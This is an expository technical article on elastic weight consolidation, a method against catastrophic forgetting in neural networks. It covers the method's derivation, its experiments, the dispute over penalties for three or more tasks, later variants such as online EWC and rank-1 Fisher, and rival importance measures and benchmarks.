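# Elastic weight consolidation: protecting important weights against catastrophic forgetting

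## The 2016 method: a penalty on changing important weights

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) is a way of training one neural network on several tasks in turn while keeping most of what it learned on the earlier ones. A neural network turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a label, using a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are. EWC adds a penalty to the loss that grows as the weights move away from their old values, and grows fastest for the weights that mattered most to the old task.

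Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016) introduced elastic weight consolidation (EWC) in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* and tested it on handwritten digits and Atari video games. All but one of the fourteen researchers worked at DeepMind, the London AI laboratory. They were studying continual learning, which means training one network on a sequence of tasks without free access to the data from earlier tasks. In *On the Computation of the Fisher Information in Continual Learning*, van de Ven (2025) still counted EWC among the field's most popular methods and noted that a large proportion of continual learning studies use it as a baseline.

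### Forgetting and spare capacity

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on 17 addition problems containing a one until it had mastered them, and then on 17 problems containing a two. After one round of training on the second set, the network could no longer answer the first set correctly. It even got worse at 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets. When training on a new task makes a network abruptly worse at earlier ones, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

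Forgetting happens because gradient descent, the standard training procedure, moves every weight in whichever direction lowers the current loss. While the network trains on task B, that loss contains no term for task A, so the weights that A depended on drift to values that suit B. Mixing the data of both tasks prevents this, because each step then lowers the two losses together. But this requires keeping the old data, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues objected that a store of examples for replay (mixing them into later training) would grow in proportion to the number of tasks.

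The method relies on deep networks having far more weights than a single task needs. Many different settings of those weights perform equally well, so some good solution for task B probably lies close to the solution already found for task A. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) described this geometrically in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*. If the loss of task A curves upwards along only a few directions in the space of weights, the remaining directions are nearly flat, and later training can move along them with little effect on performance on A. This argument is not a proof, and Aich's (2021) tutorial on the method, *Elastic Weight Consolidation (EWC)*, lists the overlap between the good regions of all tasks as an assumption. The assumption fails if two tasks require opposite answers to the same input, unless the network also receives a signal indicating which task it faces.

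Training still has to find this nearby solution. Kirkpatrick and colleagues pictured a spring tying each weight to its old value, hence the word "elastic". If every spring were stiff enough to protect the weights that matter for A, the springs would also hold the other weights in place and leave little freedom for learning B. Each spring therefore needs its own stiffness, which can be derived from a probabilistic argument.

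### Deriving the penalty

Write θ for the full set of weights, and D_A and D_B for the data of the two tasks. In probabilistic terms, training searches for the θ that is most probable given the data. Assume that the two datasets are independent once θ is given. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then yields

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A).

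The left side is the quantity one would maximise with access to both datasets. On the right, log p(D_B | θ) is the negative of the loss on task B, and training can ignore the last term because it does not depend on θ. (Kirkpatrick and colleagues mistakenly wrote the last term as log p(D_B), as Huszár (2017) pointed out in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, but the error makes no practical difference.) All the information from task A that training uses is therefore in p(θ | D_A), the distribution over weights after training on A, which serves as a prior for task B.

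Nobody can compute that distribution exactly for a deep network. EWC uses the Laplace approximation, which replaces it by a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on its peak. The peak is θ*_A, the weights at which training on A ended. Expanding the negative logarithm around this point to second order gives

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ constant + ½ (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A).

There is no first-order term because the slope at a minimum is zero. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which measures curvature. Curvature indicates how important a weight is because the higher it is, the more a small change in the weight raises the loss on A.

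Second derivatives are expensive in a large network, so EWC substitutes the Fisher information, which needs only first derivatives. For weight i it is

F_i = E_x E_y [ (∂ log p_θ(y | x) / ∂θ_i)² ], evaluated at θ = θ*_A,

where E_x averages over the inputs of task A and E_y over labels drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities. (A cheaper variant, the empirical Fisher, takes the labels from the data instead.) In words, F_i is the average squared gradient of the log-probability of those labels, and it tells how strongly the predictions respond to a small change in weight i. The squaring is essential: at a minimum the gradients of single examples cancel out on average, while their squares add up. Near a good minimum the Fisher information matches the curvature of the loss, and because it is an average of squares it can never be negative, so the penalty can never reward the network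 for moving away from the old solution.

Huszár's derivation spells out what remains. If the network predicts task A almost perfectly, H is roughly N_A·F, the number of training examples times the Fisher matrix, plus a contribution from whatever prior existed before task A. EWC drops that prior. It also makes the diagonal approximation, keeping one score per weight and ignoring how weights interact. Finally it replaces N_A with an adjustable penalty strength λ. The replacement has a reason beyond convenience, since with finite data the Laplace approximation tends to produce too narrow a Gaussian, one that overstates how precisely task A fixes the weights. The result is the loss that the network minimises on task B:

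L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)².

The penalty discourages weights from moving away from their old values, θ*_A, and each F_i scores how important a weight is. For two tasks, the formula follows from the stated approximations. For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed adding another penalty, but Huszár disputed this step.

### What the method stores and costs

EWC stores three numbers for each weight: its current value, its anchor and its importance score. After task A, its data can be discarded. The diagonal approximation makes the method practical. A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 400 units and ten outputs has about 478,000 weights, and its full Fisher matrix would have about 229 billion entries. As *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging* (2021) explains, the memory needed for the full matrix grows with the square of the number of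 weights, whereas estimating the diagonal takes roughly as much computation as training on the same number of examples.

That estimate requires a separate pass over the data at the end of each task. Zenke and colleagues added that an exact calculation must sum over every possible label, so the amount of computation grows with the number of outputs. This hardly matters for a model that classifies ten digits, but it does for one that chooses among tens of thousands of words.

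The name "consolidation" comes from neuroscience. When a mouse learns a skill, some of the connections between its neurons (synapses) grow stronger and larger. They stay enlarged while the mouse learns other things, and erasing the enlarged parts erases the skill. In *Enabling Continual Learning in Neural Networks*, a post on DeepMind's website, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) distinguished this synaptic consolidation from systems consolidation, in which the brain transfers memories from fast-learning to slow-learning regions, partly by recalling them. Only the synaptic kind motivated EWC's design, and the importance scores come from the Bayesian derivation.

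### An example with two weights

A simple example is a model with two weights. Task A's loss is ½[10(θ1 − 1)² + 0.1(θ2 − 1)²], which has its minimum at (1, 1) and is a hundred times more sensitive to θ1 than to θ2. Task B's loss is ½(θ1 + θ2 − 4)², which is zero whenever the weights add up to 4, so B has infinitely many solutions. These solutions differ greatly in how much they raise A's loss.

B's loss depends only on the sum of the two weights, so plain gradient descent on B pushes both equally and ends at (2, 2). A uniform penalty can use the average of the two curvatures, 5.05, for each weight. EWC uses each weight's own curvature, 10 or 0.1, as its importance score, here with λ = 1.

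| Training on task B | Final weights | Loss on A | Loss on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | (2.00, 2.00) | 5.05 | 0 |
| Uniform penalty, 5.05 per weight | (1.28, 1.28) | 0.41 | 1.03 |
| EWC, λ = 1 | (1.02, 2.80) | 0.16 | 0.016 |

EWC barely moves θ1 and makes nearly all of the change in θ2. Tuning the uniform penalty does not close the gap, because a uniform penalty strong enough to hold A's loss at 0.16 would leave B's at about 1.34. The example favors EWC because task A's loss is exactly quadratic and its two weights do not interact, so the penalty equals the true loss on A and EWC finds the best compromise between the tasks. In a real network, weights interact and the penalty resembles A's loss only near the anchor.

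### Permuted digits

The first experiments used MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten digits. For each task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random way. A fully connected network has no built-in information about which pixels are neighbours, so all the tasks were equally hard for it, but each required a different solution. They trained the network on each task in turn for a fixed time and did not use that task's training data again.

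When the network was trained on three such tasks in sequence with no penalty, its performance on task A dropped, as expected, once training on B began, and dropped further with C. A uniform penalty protected A much better but kept the network from learning B properly. With EWC, the network learned the new tasks and stayed accurate on the old ones, as in the two-weight example.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compared EWC with dropout on a longer sequence of tasks. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, and earlier researchers had used it against forgetting with reasonable results on no more than two rearrangements. To help dropout, Kirkpatrick and colleagues searched over 50 random combinations of settings and stopped training on a task when the error over all tasks seen so far kept rising. Dropout still fell behind as tasks accumulated, while the error under EWC grew only modestly.

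They also asked whether the tasks shared weights or divided the network between them. They scaled the Fisher matrices of two tasks so that each one's diagonal summed to 1, then computed the overlap between them. For diagonal matrices, the overlap reduces to Σ_i √(F̂_1,i F̂_2,i), where F̂ denotes the scaled scores. It is 0 if the tasks depend on entirely different weights and 1 if their scores are proportional. In a network with six hidden layers, two tasks that differed only in an 8-by-8 patch of pixels overlapped strongly at every depth. When the rearranged patch covered 26 by 26 pixels, nearly the whole image, the overlap fell in the early layers but remained in the layers near the output. That makes sense, since the inputs no longer looked alike but the ten labels were the same. The shared labels also make permuted MNIST a fairly gentle test, because later tasks never introduce a new class.

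### Atari games in sequence

The second set of experiments used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. The program was a deep Q-network, which DeepMind designed to play Atari games from the screen image. Each run used ten games drawn at random from 19 that such a network could play at human level when trained on one game alone. The games came up in random order, and each returned several times. Kirkpatrick and colleagues scaled each game's score so that 0 meant random play and 1 meant human level, capped it at 1 and added up the ten scores, for a maximum of 10. They averaged the totals over ten sets of games, with four runs per set.

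This system combined the penalty with several other features. The network had about four times as many weights as the standard version. Each game had its own biases and gains (small sets of numbers that shift and rescale the signals in every layer) and its own store of recent experience for replay within that game. A separate module identified the current game from the pixels and added a new category when no existing one fitted. The EWC penalty for a game, with λ set to 400, applied only after 20 million frames of play. Each time the game changed, the program estimated the Fisher scores from 100 small batches of stored experience.

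Without the penalty, the agent's total score stayed below 1, meaning it never retained more than one game at a time. With EWC it learned several, and the two agents' scores began to separate when they returned to games that the penalty protected. According to Geere's press report, *DeepMind's new AI learns like a human*, the EWC agent matched human players on about seven of the ten games on average. Telling the agent which game it was playing improved the results only a little, so recognizing the game was not the main obstacle. The EWC agent still performed worse than ten separate networks trained on one game each, and Kirkpatrick told reporters that the team had not shown any benefit from learning the games in sequence.

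### Testing the importance scores with noise

Inaccurate importance scores were one possible cause of the shortfall. To test the scores, Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained an agent on a single game, then added random noise to its weights during play and measured its performance. They compared noise applied equally to all weights with noise that followed the inverse of the Fisher scores, which changed the weights with low scores most, roughly as EWC permits. The agent played better with the second kind, whichever game it had learned. The scores therefore contained information about which weights mattered.

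A further test added noise only to the part of weight space where the Fisher scores implied no effect on the output. If the scores were right, play should not have suffered, but it suffered as much as under the inverse-Fisher noise. Weights that EWC had scored as irrelevant did affect play, so the method was overconfident about what later training could safely change. Kirkpatrick and colleagues thought this was probably the chief limitation of their implementation. Part of the difficulty lies in the Laplace approximation, which uses the curvature at a single point. A direction that is flat there can become steep a little further out.

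In the journal version of *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) trained a linear network with 1,000 weights to associate random patterns with yes-or-no answers, a case simple enough to solve mathematically. EWC preserved more of the old associations than plain gradient descent as the number of patterns approached the network's capacity, but did worse than gradient descent beyond it. Under EWC the importance of a weight can only accumulate, so the network becomes harder to change with every task and has no way to discard old associations. Kirkpatrick and colleagues did not see this failure in the digit or game experiments, and suspected that those networks were well below capacity.

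### A replication in 2025

The original paper came without official code and, as van de Ven notes, gave no details of how to compute the Fisher information, which makes its results harder to check. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), at the École Polytechnique Fédérale de Lausanne, repeated the digit experiments in a paper also titled *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and added a version in which each task rotates the images by a different angle. On sequences of three tasks, networks trained with EWC forgot less than those trained plainly or with a uniform penalty, particularly on the first task, but they sometimes learned the later tasks slightly less well.

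The result was weaker with ten tasks. The 2016 stopping rule ended training on most tasks after only two passes through the data, because forgetting of the old tasks triggered it before the network had finished learning the new one. Loke and colleagues therefore also ran ten full passes per task without the rule. In these runs, EWC beat plain training on rotated digits, both on the first task and overall. On permuted digits, the original paper's benchmark, plain training forgot rather little, so EWC was clearly better only on the first task.

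Their accuracy also stayed below the 2016 figures. Loke and colleagues suggested that the gap might come from differences in tuning and architecture, their limited computing budget, or "undisclosed training tricks" in the original. The replication supports the claim that EWC reduces forgetting, but gives less support to the near-perfect retention over many tasks that made the first paper famous.

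## 2017 to 2018: the dispute over three or more tasks and the methods that followed

When a third task arrives, EWC has two old tasks to protect. Kirkpatrick and colleagues gave each old task its own penalty, with its own importance scores and anchor, the weights at the end of training on that task. In December 2017, Huszár argued that from the third task on, these separate penalties no longer follow from the Bayesian derivation and count the earliest tasks more than once.

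### One anchor or several

With two tasks, a Gaussian around θ*_A stands in for everything the network learned from A. For a third task, C, the Gaussian has to stand for A and B together. The data from A are gone by then, but training on B has just minimised a function that covers both tasks, namely B's loss plus the penalty for A. Huszár applied the Laplace approximation to that function at its minimum, θ*_B. The first-order term vanishes there, as it did before. The penalty for A has the same curvature everywhere, λ_A F_A, and B's loss adds λ_B F_B. Leaving out the prior, the loss for task C becomes

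L(θ) = L_C(θ) + ½ Σ_i (λ_A F_A,i + λ_B F_B,i)(θ_i − θ*_B,i)².

This is a single penalty, anchored at the latest weights, with the importances summed. The published method keeps the penalties apart:

L(θ) = L_C(θ) + ½ Σ_i λ_A F_A,i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)² + ½ Σ_i λ_B F_B,i (θ_i − θ*_B,i)².

Keeping a penalty anchored at θ*_A counts task A's data twice. A's penalty was already applied during the training that produced θ*_B, so θ*_B is a compromise between the two tasks.

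A model with a single weight shows how much this matters. Let the losses of tasks A, B and C be ½θ², ½(θ − 2)² and ½(θ − 4)², with optima at 0, 2 and 4. Every curvature is 1, so every importance score is 1, and λ is also 1. Joint training on all three tasks gives the average, 2. In sequential training, task A leaves the weight at 0, and task B, with A's penalty in place, moves it to 1. With a single penalty for C, ½ · 2(θ − 1)², the weight ends at 2, the same value as in joint training. With separate penalties, ½θ² for A and ½(θ − 1)² for B, it ends at 5/3. That is a weighted average of 0, 2 and 4 in which A counts for 1/2, B for 1/6 and C for 1/3. A counts for the most because B's penalty is anchored at 1, halfway between the optima of A and B, so half of that penalty's contribution also goes to A.

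Adding more tasks of the same kind does not reduce the imbalance. Task A keeps half of the total weight however many follow. After ten tasks, the ninth counts for 1/90, whereas equal treatment would give each task 1/10. Merging the penalties does not help either. Two quadratic penalties do add up to a single quadratic penalty, as Kirkpatrick and colleagues had remarked, but in the example their sum is centred at 1/2, while the latest weight is 1.

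Huszár conceded that a suitable choice of λ for each task can offset the bias, and that experimenters who set λ automatically may never notice the bias. In the example, λ_A = 1/2 and λ_B = 3/2 bring the separate penalties to 2, and all three tasks count equally. Adding a fourth task would require different values, so the correction depends on knowing the number of tasks in advance.

One can also keep separate penalties without the bias by shifting their anchors. Huszár's formula subtracts the influence of the earlier tasks from each new anchor. Here it moves B's anchor from 1 to 2, B's own optimum. Separate penalties are useful when an old dataset becomes available again, because one can drop its penalty and learn the dataset afresh.

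### The reply and the experiments

In 2018 the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, which had published EWC, printed the criticism and a reply from Kirkpatrick and colleagues, *The Elastic Weight Consolidation Penalty is Empirically Valid*. They argued that the assumptions behind the criticism hold in linear regression but not in their networks, so the better of the two penalties should be chosen by experiment.

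This is a serious objection. In the one-weight example, every loss is a parabola, training always reaches the minimum, and A's curvature is the same at 1 as at 0, but none of this is guaranteed in a deep network. If training on B stops early, the first-order term at θ*_B is not zero. F_A describes the network's sensitivity at θ*_A and may be wrong at θ*_B, where the single penalty applies it. The old anchor also has a practical merit, because the network is known to have performed task A well at θ*_A.

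In *Progress & Compress* (2018), Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues, three of whom also co-wrote the original EWC paper, expected a single moving anchor to preserve older tasks less well for this reason. They tested it on five permuted-digit tasks with a very small network, and left the settings untuned to imitate a problem too hard to train to convergence. Separate penalties kept accuracy on the first task higher, but that result fits both accounts, since extra weight on the first task is the bias that Huszár predicted. In a longer test, on characters from 50 alphabets, they found no significant difference in how well the two versions retained the first alphabet.

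Average accuracy over all tasks is the fairer measure here. Ritter, Botev and Barber (2018), in *Online Structured Laplace Approximations For Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared the penalties on a sequence of 50 permuted-digit tasks, and the single penalty kept the higher average throughout training. To check whether outdated importance scores hurt performance, they also tested a variant that went back to the old data after each task, which continual learning does not allow, and measured every task's curvature again at the latest weights. This made no significant difference.

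The exchange established that, from the third task on, the published penalties differ from those given by repeated Laplace approximation, and that with equal λ they favour early tasks. It did not settle which version works better in a deep network, and both stayed in use. *Three types of incremental learning* (2022) still defines EWC with a separate penalty and anchor for each earlier context. Two studies that report results for "EWC" may therefore have minimised different losses.

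### Online EWC

Schwarz and colleagues turned the single penalty into a method they called online EWC. It keeps one anchor, the latest weights, and one running importance score per weight. After task k the program updates the scores by

F*_k = γ F*_(k−1) + F_k,

where γ is a decay factor below 1, and during task k the penalty is ½ Σ_i γ F*_(k−1),i (θ_i − θ*_(k−1),i)². In the one-weight example this gives tasks A, B and C relative weights of γ², γ and 1. With γ = 0.95, the value they used for the 50 alphabets, the first task's scores have shrunk to about 8% of their original size by the time the fiftieth task arrives, if no task repeats.

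The decay counters the build-up of importance that Kirkpatrick and colleagues had described in 2017. Under online EWC, the network gradually forgets old tasks, which frees capacity for new ones. This suits settings where tasks recur, because training on a task again restores what was lost. Schwarz and colleagues found that a lower γ could improve overall performance in such settings. The program has to detect when the task changes, but it doesn't have to identify the task.

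They also rescaled each task's Fisher scores to a common size. A network that puts nearly all its probability on one choice has larger Fisher scores than one that spreads it across several, so without rescaling, some tasks would get more protection merely because the network's choices on them were more certain.

*Generalized Variational Continual Learning* later gave a second derivation of online EWC. It starts from variational continual learning, a rival Bayesian method that also carries a Gaussian over the weights from task to task, but fits it by optimisation instead of expanding around a peak. The paper adds a setting that controls how much the data count in this fit, and at one extreme the method becomes online EWC.

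### Progress and Compress

Schwarz and colleagues' main proposal uses online EWC as a component. A penalty on the weights protects old tasks but makes new ones harder to learn, so they use two networks of fixed size. The "active column" learns the current task, and the "knowledge base" stores what the system has learned so far.

Training alternates between two phases. In the progress phase, the knowledge base is frozen and the active column learns the new task without a penalty. Small connecting layers feed it the knowledge base's internal signals, so it can reuse old features. In the compress phase, the active column is frozen and the knowledge base learns to reproduce the active column's outputs on the new task's inputs, a process called distillation. The online EWC penalty applies only in this phase, to the knowledge base's weights. Distillation is useful for games, where one may award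 thousands of points at a time and another only one, because the knowledge base copies the active column's choices and the scale of the rewards doesn't affect its training.

Schwarz and colleagues treated each of the 50 alphabets as one task. They trained to convergence on each, went through the whole sequence up to five times and measured accuracy across all alphabets.

| Method | Accuracy after one pass | Accuracy after five passes | Parameters |
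|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC, separate penalties | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
| Online EWC | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| Progress and Compress | 70.3% | 82.8% | 659,000 |
| One network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.68 million |

After one pass, the three protected methods are too close to rank, since reordering the alphabets shifted each result by three to five points. After five passes, Progress and Compress is ahead but still scores well below separate networks. The large parameter count for EWC comes from storing every old penalty. Storing only their sum would avoid this, as Schwarz and colleagues acknowledged, so memory is a weaker argument for the single anchor than it appears from the table.

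Atari experiments showed more clearly how much the penalty hinders learning a new task. After training on one to five other games, a network under either version of EWC reached only 49% to 57% of a fresh network's score on a new game. The active column, reset before each game, reached 125% to 129%. This comparison favors Progress and Compress because the active column does not have to retain earlier games. The knowledge base does, and Schwarz and colleagues tested it on six games with five visits to each. It clearly beat both versions of EWC on several games and was level or slightly behind on the others.

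### Interactions between weights

Both sides of the dispute took the diagonal approximation for granted. Suppose a task's loss is 5(θ1 + θ2 − 2)², so that only the sum of two weights matters. Starting from a minimum, raising one weight by d and lowering the other by d leaves the loss unchanged, while raising both by d increases it by 20d². The diagonal penalty is 10d² in either case. It discourages the harmless change and is half as large as it should be for the harmful one. No choice of λ can correct both errors, because λ scales both penalties by the same factor.

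Ritter and colleagues restored the interactions between weights in the same layer. Take a layer that multiplies its inputs a by a weight matrix W. For a single training example, the second derivative of the loss with respect to weights W_ij and W_kl is

a_j a_l H_ik,

where H is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs before the nonlinearity. The first two factors depend only on the inputs and the last only on the outputs. The whole block of curvature for the layer is therefore a Kronecker product, Q ⊗ H, which multiplies every entry of one small matrix, Q = aaᵀ, by every entry of another. Over a full dataset this is no longer exact. The method averages Q and H separately, as though they were independent, and it ignores interactions between layers.

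The two factors take up far less space than the full block of curvature. In the network that Ritter and colleagues trained on permuted digits, the first layer connects 784 pixels to 100 units through 78,400 weights. Its full block would have about 6.1 billion entries, whereas the two factors have about 625,000 in total, roughly eight times as many as the diagonal. For the layer between the two sets of 100 hidden units, the factors have only twice as many entries as the diagonal. Computing the penalty doesn't require the full block either, because multiplying the change in W by H on one side and Q on the other gives the same result as multiplying by the block. However, a sum of Kronecker products is not in general a Kronecker product, so a running total over many tasks needs either a pair of factors for each task or a further approximation.

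With the Kronecker-factored penalty, average accuracy stayed above 90% across the 50 permuted-digit tasks, close to that of a network trained on all the data at once. The diagonal version did substantially worse, with lower accuracy on the first task, on the latest task and on average at each of the three penalty strengths that Ritter and colleagues examined in detail. At a penalty strength of λ = 3, the Kronecker-factored network did about equally well on the first task and the latest. They found no setting that achieved this balance for the diagonal network, which either forgot the old tasks or failed to learn the new ones properly.

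They also trained a convolutional network on five image collections in turn: handwritten digits, letters in computer fonts, clothing, house numbers and CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The network had a separate output layer for each collection. This experiment crossed the choice of anchor with the choice of curvature, and gave these average accuracies at the end of the sequence:

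| Penalty | Diagonal | Kronecker-factored |
|---|---|---|
| One per task, separate anchors | 82.96% | 85.32% |
| Single, importances summed | 82.71% | 85.40% |
| Single, curvature measured again on old data | 82.55% | 85.35% |

Changing the anchors moved the average by at most a quarter of a point, while restoring the interactions gained 2.4 to 2.8 points. This evidence suggests that the 2017 dispute concerned the smaller of EWC's two approximation errors.

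### One direction for diffusion models

A diagonal approximation can fail much worse than this. *Avoid Catastrophic Forgetting with Rank-1 Fisher from Diffusion Models* (Wang, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) studies an extreme case, diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. When an image is almost entirely noise, the best prediction of the noise is a rescaled copy of the input, so every training example pushes the weights in nearly the same direction. The empirical Fisher is the average of ggᵀ over the examples' gradients g. If all the gradients lie along one line, this average is a rank-1 matrix, which means it is determined by a single direction and a scale.

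Wang and colleagues checked this on a diffusion model small enough to compute the full matrix. At the noise level where the pattern was strongest, the second-largest eigenvalue (the curvature along the next most important direction) was 2.2% of the largest. The diagonal approximation had a relative error close to 100% at every noise level, because almost all the curvature lay in the interactions between weights.

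Their penalty replaces the diagonal with the mean gradient μ:

(λ/2) c (μᵀ(θ − θ*))², where c = E[(μᵀg)²] / ‖μ‖⁴.

The method stores one number per weight, as the diagonal does, and resists movement only along μ. The formula needs a nonzero mean gradient, so it works only if training stopped slightly short of an exact minimum. Wang and colleagues also kept a separate anchor for each task, eight years after Huszár's note.

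By itself, the new penalty helped little. On handwritten digits it led to slightly more forgetting than diagonal EWC, and both produced poor images. It helped more when Wang and colleagues combined it with replay, in which the previous model generates images of the old classes and the new model learns to match its predictions on them. Their hardest test split the thousand classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection, into 20 tasks. They scored the images by Fréchet Inception Distance, a statistical measure of how far generated images differ from real ones (lower is better), and defined forgetting as the average rise in that score after a task was learned. Forgetting was 46.2 with replay alone, 25.8 with replay and diagonal EWC, and 15.2 with replay and the rank-1 penalty. Adding the rank-1 penalty to replay lowered the average distance over all tasks from 69.0 to 48.5, while adding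 diagonal EWC instead raised it to 73.8. A model trained on all the classes together scored 11.7. Wang and colleagues attribute the penalty's dependence on replay to the tasks having separate solutions. In their account, a penalty can keep a network near weights that suit every task only if training first finds such weights, and replay steers training toward them.

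## 2017 to 2026: rival importance measures, benchmark results and diagnosed faults

EWC's penalty works with any set of importance scores, and within a year of the first paper two groups had proposed alternatives to the Fisher information. Both groups kept one score per weight and changed only how they computed it.

### Synaptic Intelligence

Zenke and colleagues scored the weights during training instead of afterwards. Each training step t moves weight i by a small amount Δθ_i(t). To first order this changes the loss by g_i(t)Δθ_i(t), where g_i is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight. Summed over all steps, with the sign reversed, these terms give the weight's share of the total reduction in loss:

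ω_i = −Σ_t g_i(t) Δθ_i(t).

A weight can earn a lot of credit on a shallow slope simply by travelling far. Synaptic Intelligence therefore divides the credit by the squared distance D_i between the weight's values at the start and end of the task:

Ω_i = ω_i / (D_i² + ξ).

The small constant ξ prevents division by zero. Each weight's scores from successive tasks add up to Ω_i, and the penalty is c Σ_i Ω_i (θ_i − θ*_i)², where c sets the strength and the single anchor θ* is the set of weights learned by the end of the latest completed task.

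The case of a single weight with the loss ½h(θ − θ*)² shows why the division makes sense. Training that starts at a distance d from the minimum lowers the loss by ½hd², and dividing by d² leaves h/2. With c = 1 and ξ = 0, the penalty is then ½h(θ − θ*)², the same as the old loss. The match is no longer exact when weights interact.

Synaptic Intelligence needs no separate pass over the data, but its importance estimates depend on how the weights moved during training. In a pretrained network, a weight that already has a useful value may hardly move and so be rated unimportant. *Continual Learning Mechanisms Compose for Long-Horizon Memorization* (2026) uses the method but notes that it multiplies the slope of the loss on the data by a step that also reflects any penalties and any clipping of large gradients.

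### Memory Aware Synapses

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measured how strongly the network's output F(x; θ) responds to each weight, whether or not the output is correct. Averaged over N inputs, the score is

Ω_i = (1/N) Σ_k | ∂‖F(x_k; θ)‖² / ∂θ_i |.

Using the squared length of the output vector requires only one gradient per input, instead of one for each output. The penalty has the same form as before.

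The formula contains no labels, so the scores can be computed from whatever inputs the network meets after deployment. Aljundi and colleagues gave the example of a network for a surveillance camera that always films under the same conditions. The network can forget how to handle other conditions, which frees capacity for new tasks. They also gave a technical reason for leaving out the loss. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where its gradients are close to zero, but the output is not at a minimum and its gradients stay large. Nine years later, near-zero loss gradients became the main diagnosis of EWC's faults.

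### How the measures are related

The three measures have different motivations, but Benzing (2022) argued in *Unifying Importance Based Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses both approximate the square root of the Fisher information. An earlier version, *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* (2020), gives the derivations and experiments.

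Synaptic Intelligence overestimates how much credit each weight deserves for reducing the loss. Training estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples, which gives g + σ, where g is the true gradient and σ is noise. Under plain gradient descent with a step size of 1, the correct credit for a step is g(g + σ), which averages g². But the method uses the same noisy batch for both the slope and the step, so it records (g + σ)², which averages g² plus the variance of the noise. Zenke and colleagues knew that noise inflated the scores. Benzing measured the excess and found it five to six times as large as the correct credit.

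The square root comes from Adam, the optimiser used in these experiments. Adam divides each step by √v, where v is a running average of squared gradients that roughly approximates the Fisher information. The recorded credit therefore adds up to roughly v/√v, or √v.

Benzing assumed that the network classifies its training images confidently, which makes the Memory Aware Synapses score nearly proportional to the average absolute gradient of the log-probability. The Fisher information averages the square of the same gradient, so if the gradients follow a bell curve centred near zero, the average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of the Fisher information. The measured correlation between the two was about 0.9 on permuted digits and close to 1 on a sequence of CIFAR photograph tasks.

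Benzing then trained networks with each measure, including a version of Synaptic Intelligence with the noise error removed and one that kept nothing else:

| Importance score | Permuted digits | CIFAR sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Synaptic Intelligence | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| The same, noise error only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| The same, noise error removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
| Memory Aware Synapses | 97.3% | 73.7% |
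| Square root of the Fisher | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

Synaptic Intelligence works well because of the noise error, and correcting that error makes it worse. Benzing also predicted that the method would perform worse with large batches, which contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, its accuracy on the CIFAR sequence fell to 70.0%, while a method that used an estimate of the square root directly stayed at 74.4%. This is good evidence for the explanation, since there is no reason to expect such a drop from the original motivation. The agreement in accuracy may not hold on other benchmarks, because these are fairly easy and never require choosing between classes from different tasks.

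### Three settings for the same tasks

Early on, some researchers reported that EWC worked well on a benchmark, while others reported that it failed on what looked like the same one. *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019) traced much of the disagreement to what information the network is given when it is tested. The paper used split MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each, starting with 0 and 1, then 2 and 3.

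In the easiest setting, task-incremental learning, the network receives a label for the digit's pair and has separate outputs for each pair. In domain-incremental learning, it does not receive this label, but all pairs share the same two outputs, so it only has to classify the digit as the first or second of its pair. In class-incremental learning, it must distinguish among all ten digits.

| Training method | Task known | Task unknown, same outputs | Class-incremental |
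|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 87.19% | 59.21% | 19.90% |
| EWC | 98.64% | 63.95% | 20.01% |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 99.09% | 65.36% | 19.99% |
| Replay of generated images | 99.61% | 96.83% | 91.79% |
| All data together | 99.66% | 98.42% | 97.94% |

A network that recognises only the last two digits it learned scores 20%. Poor tuning doesn't explain the failure, because van de Ven and Tolias chose the penalty strengths using the test data, which should have inflated the scores. Replaying just one stored image per class beat every penalty in the class-incremental setting.

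This happens because the first task's loss never compares a 0 with a 2. A classifier gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. During the first task the softmax includes only the outputs for 0 and 1, so the weights leading to outputs 2 and 3 have no importance. In the second task every image is a 2 or a 3, so the network can lower its loss by raising those two outputs for all inputs, and the penalty does not prevent this. The network then labels a 0 as a 2 or a 3.

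Better importance scores alone cannot make the network distinguish old classes from new ones. EWC's derivation assumes that the probability of the old data remains the same function of the weights when a new task arrives. But adding classes changes that function, because the probability of an old label now also depends on the outputs for the new classes. Replay trains the network on old images while those outputs are active, so it can learn the distinction directly.

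### Five ways to compute the Fisher

Researchers who use EWC's own importance measure may still get different values, because van de Ven found five ways of computing it in papers and public code. For each input, the exact calculation squares the gradient for every class and weights it by that class's predicted probability. It can use all the old training examples or a random subset. A faster method samples one label per example from the model's predicted probabilities, which gives a noisier estimate that is correct on average. The empirical Fisher uses the label in the data instead.

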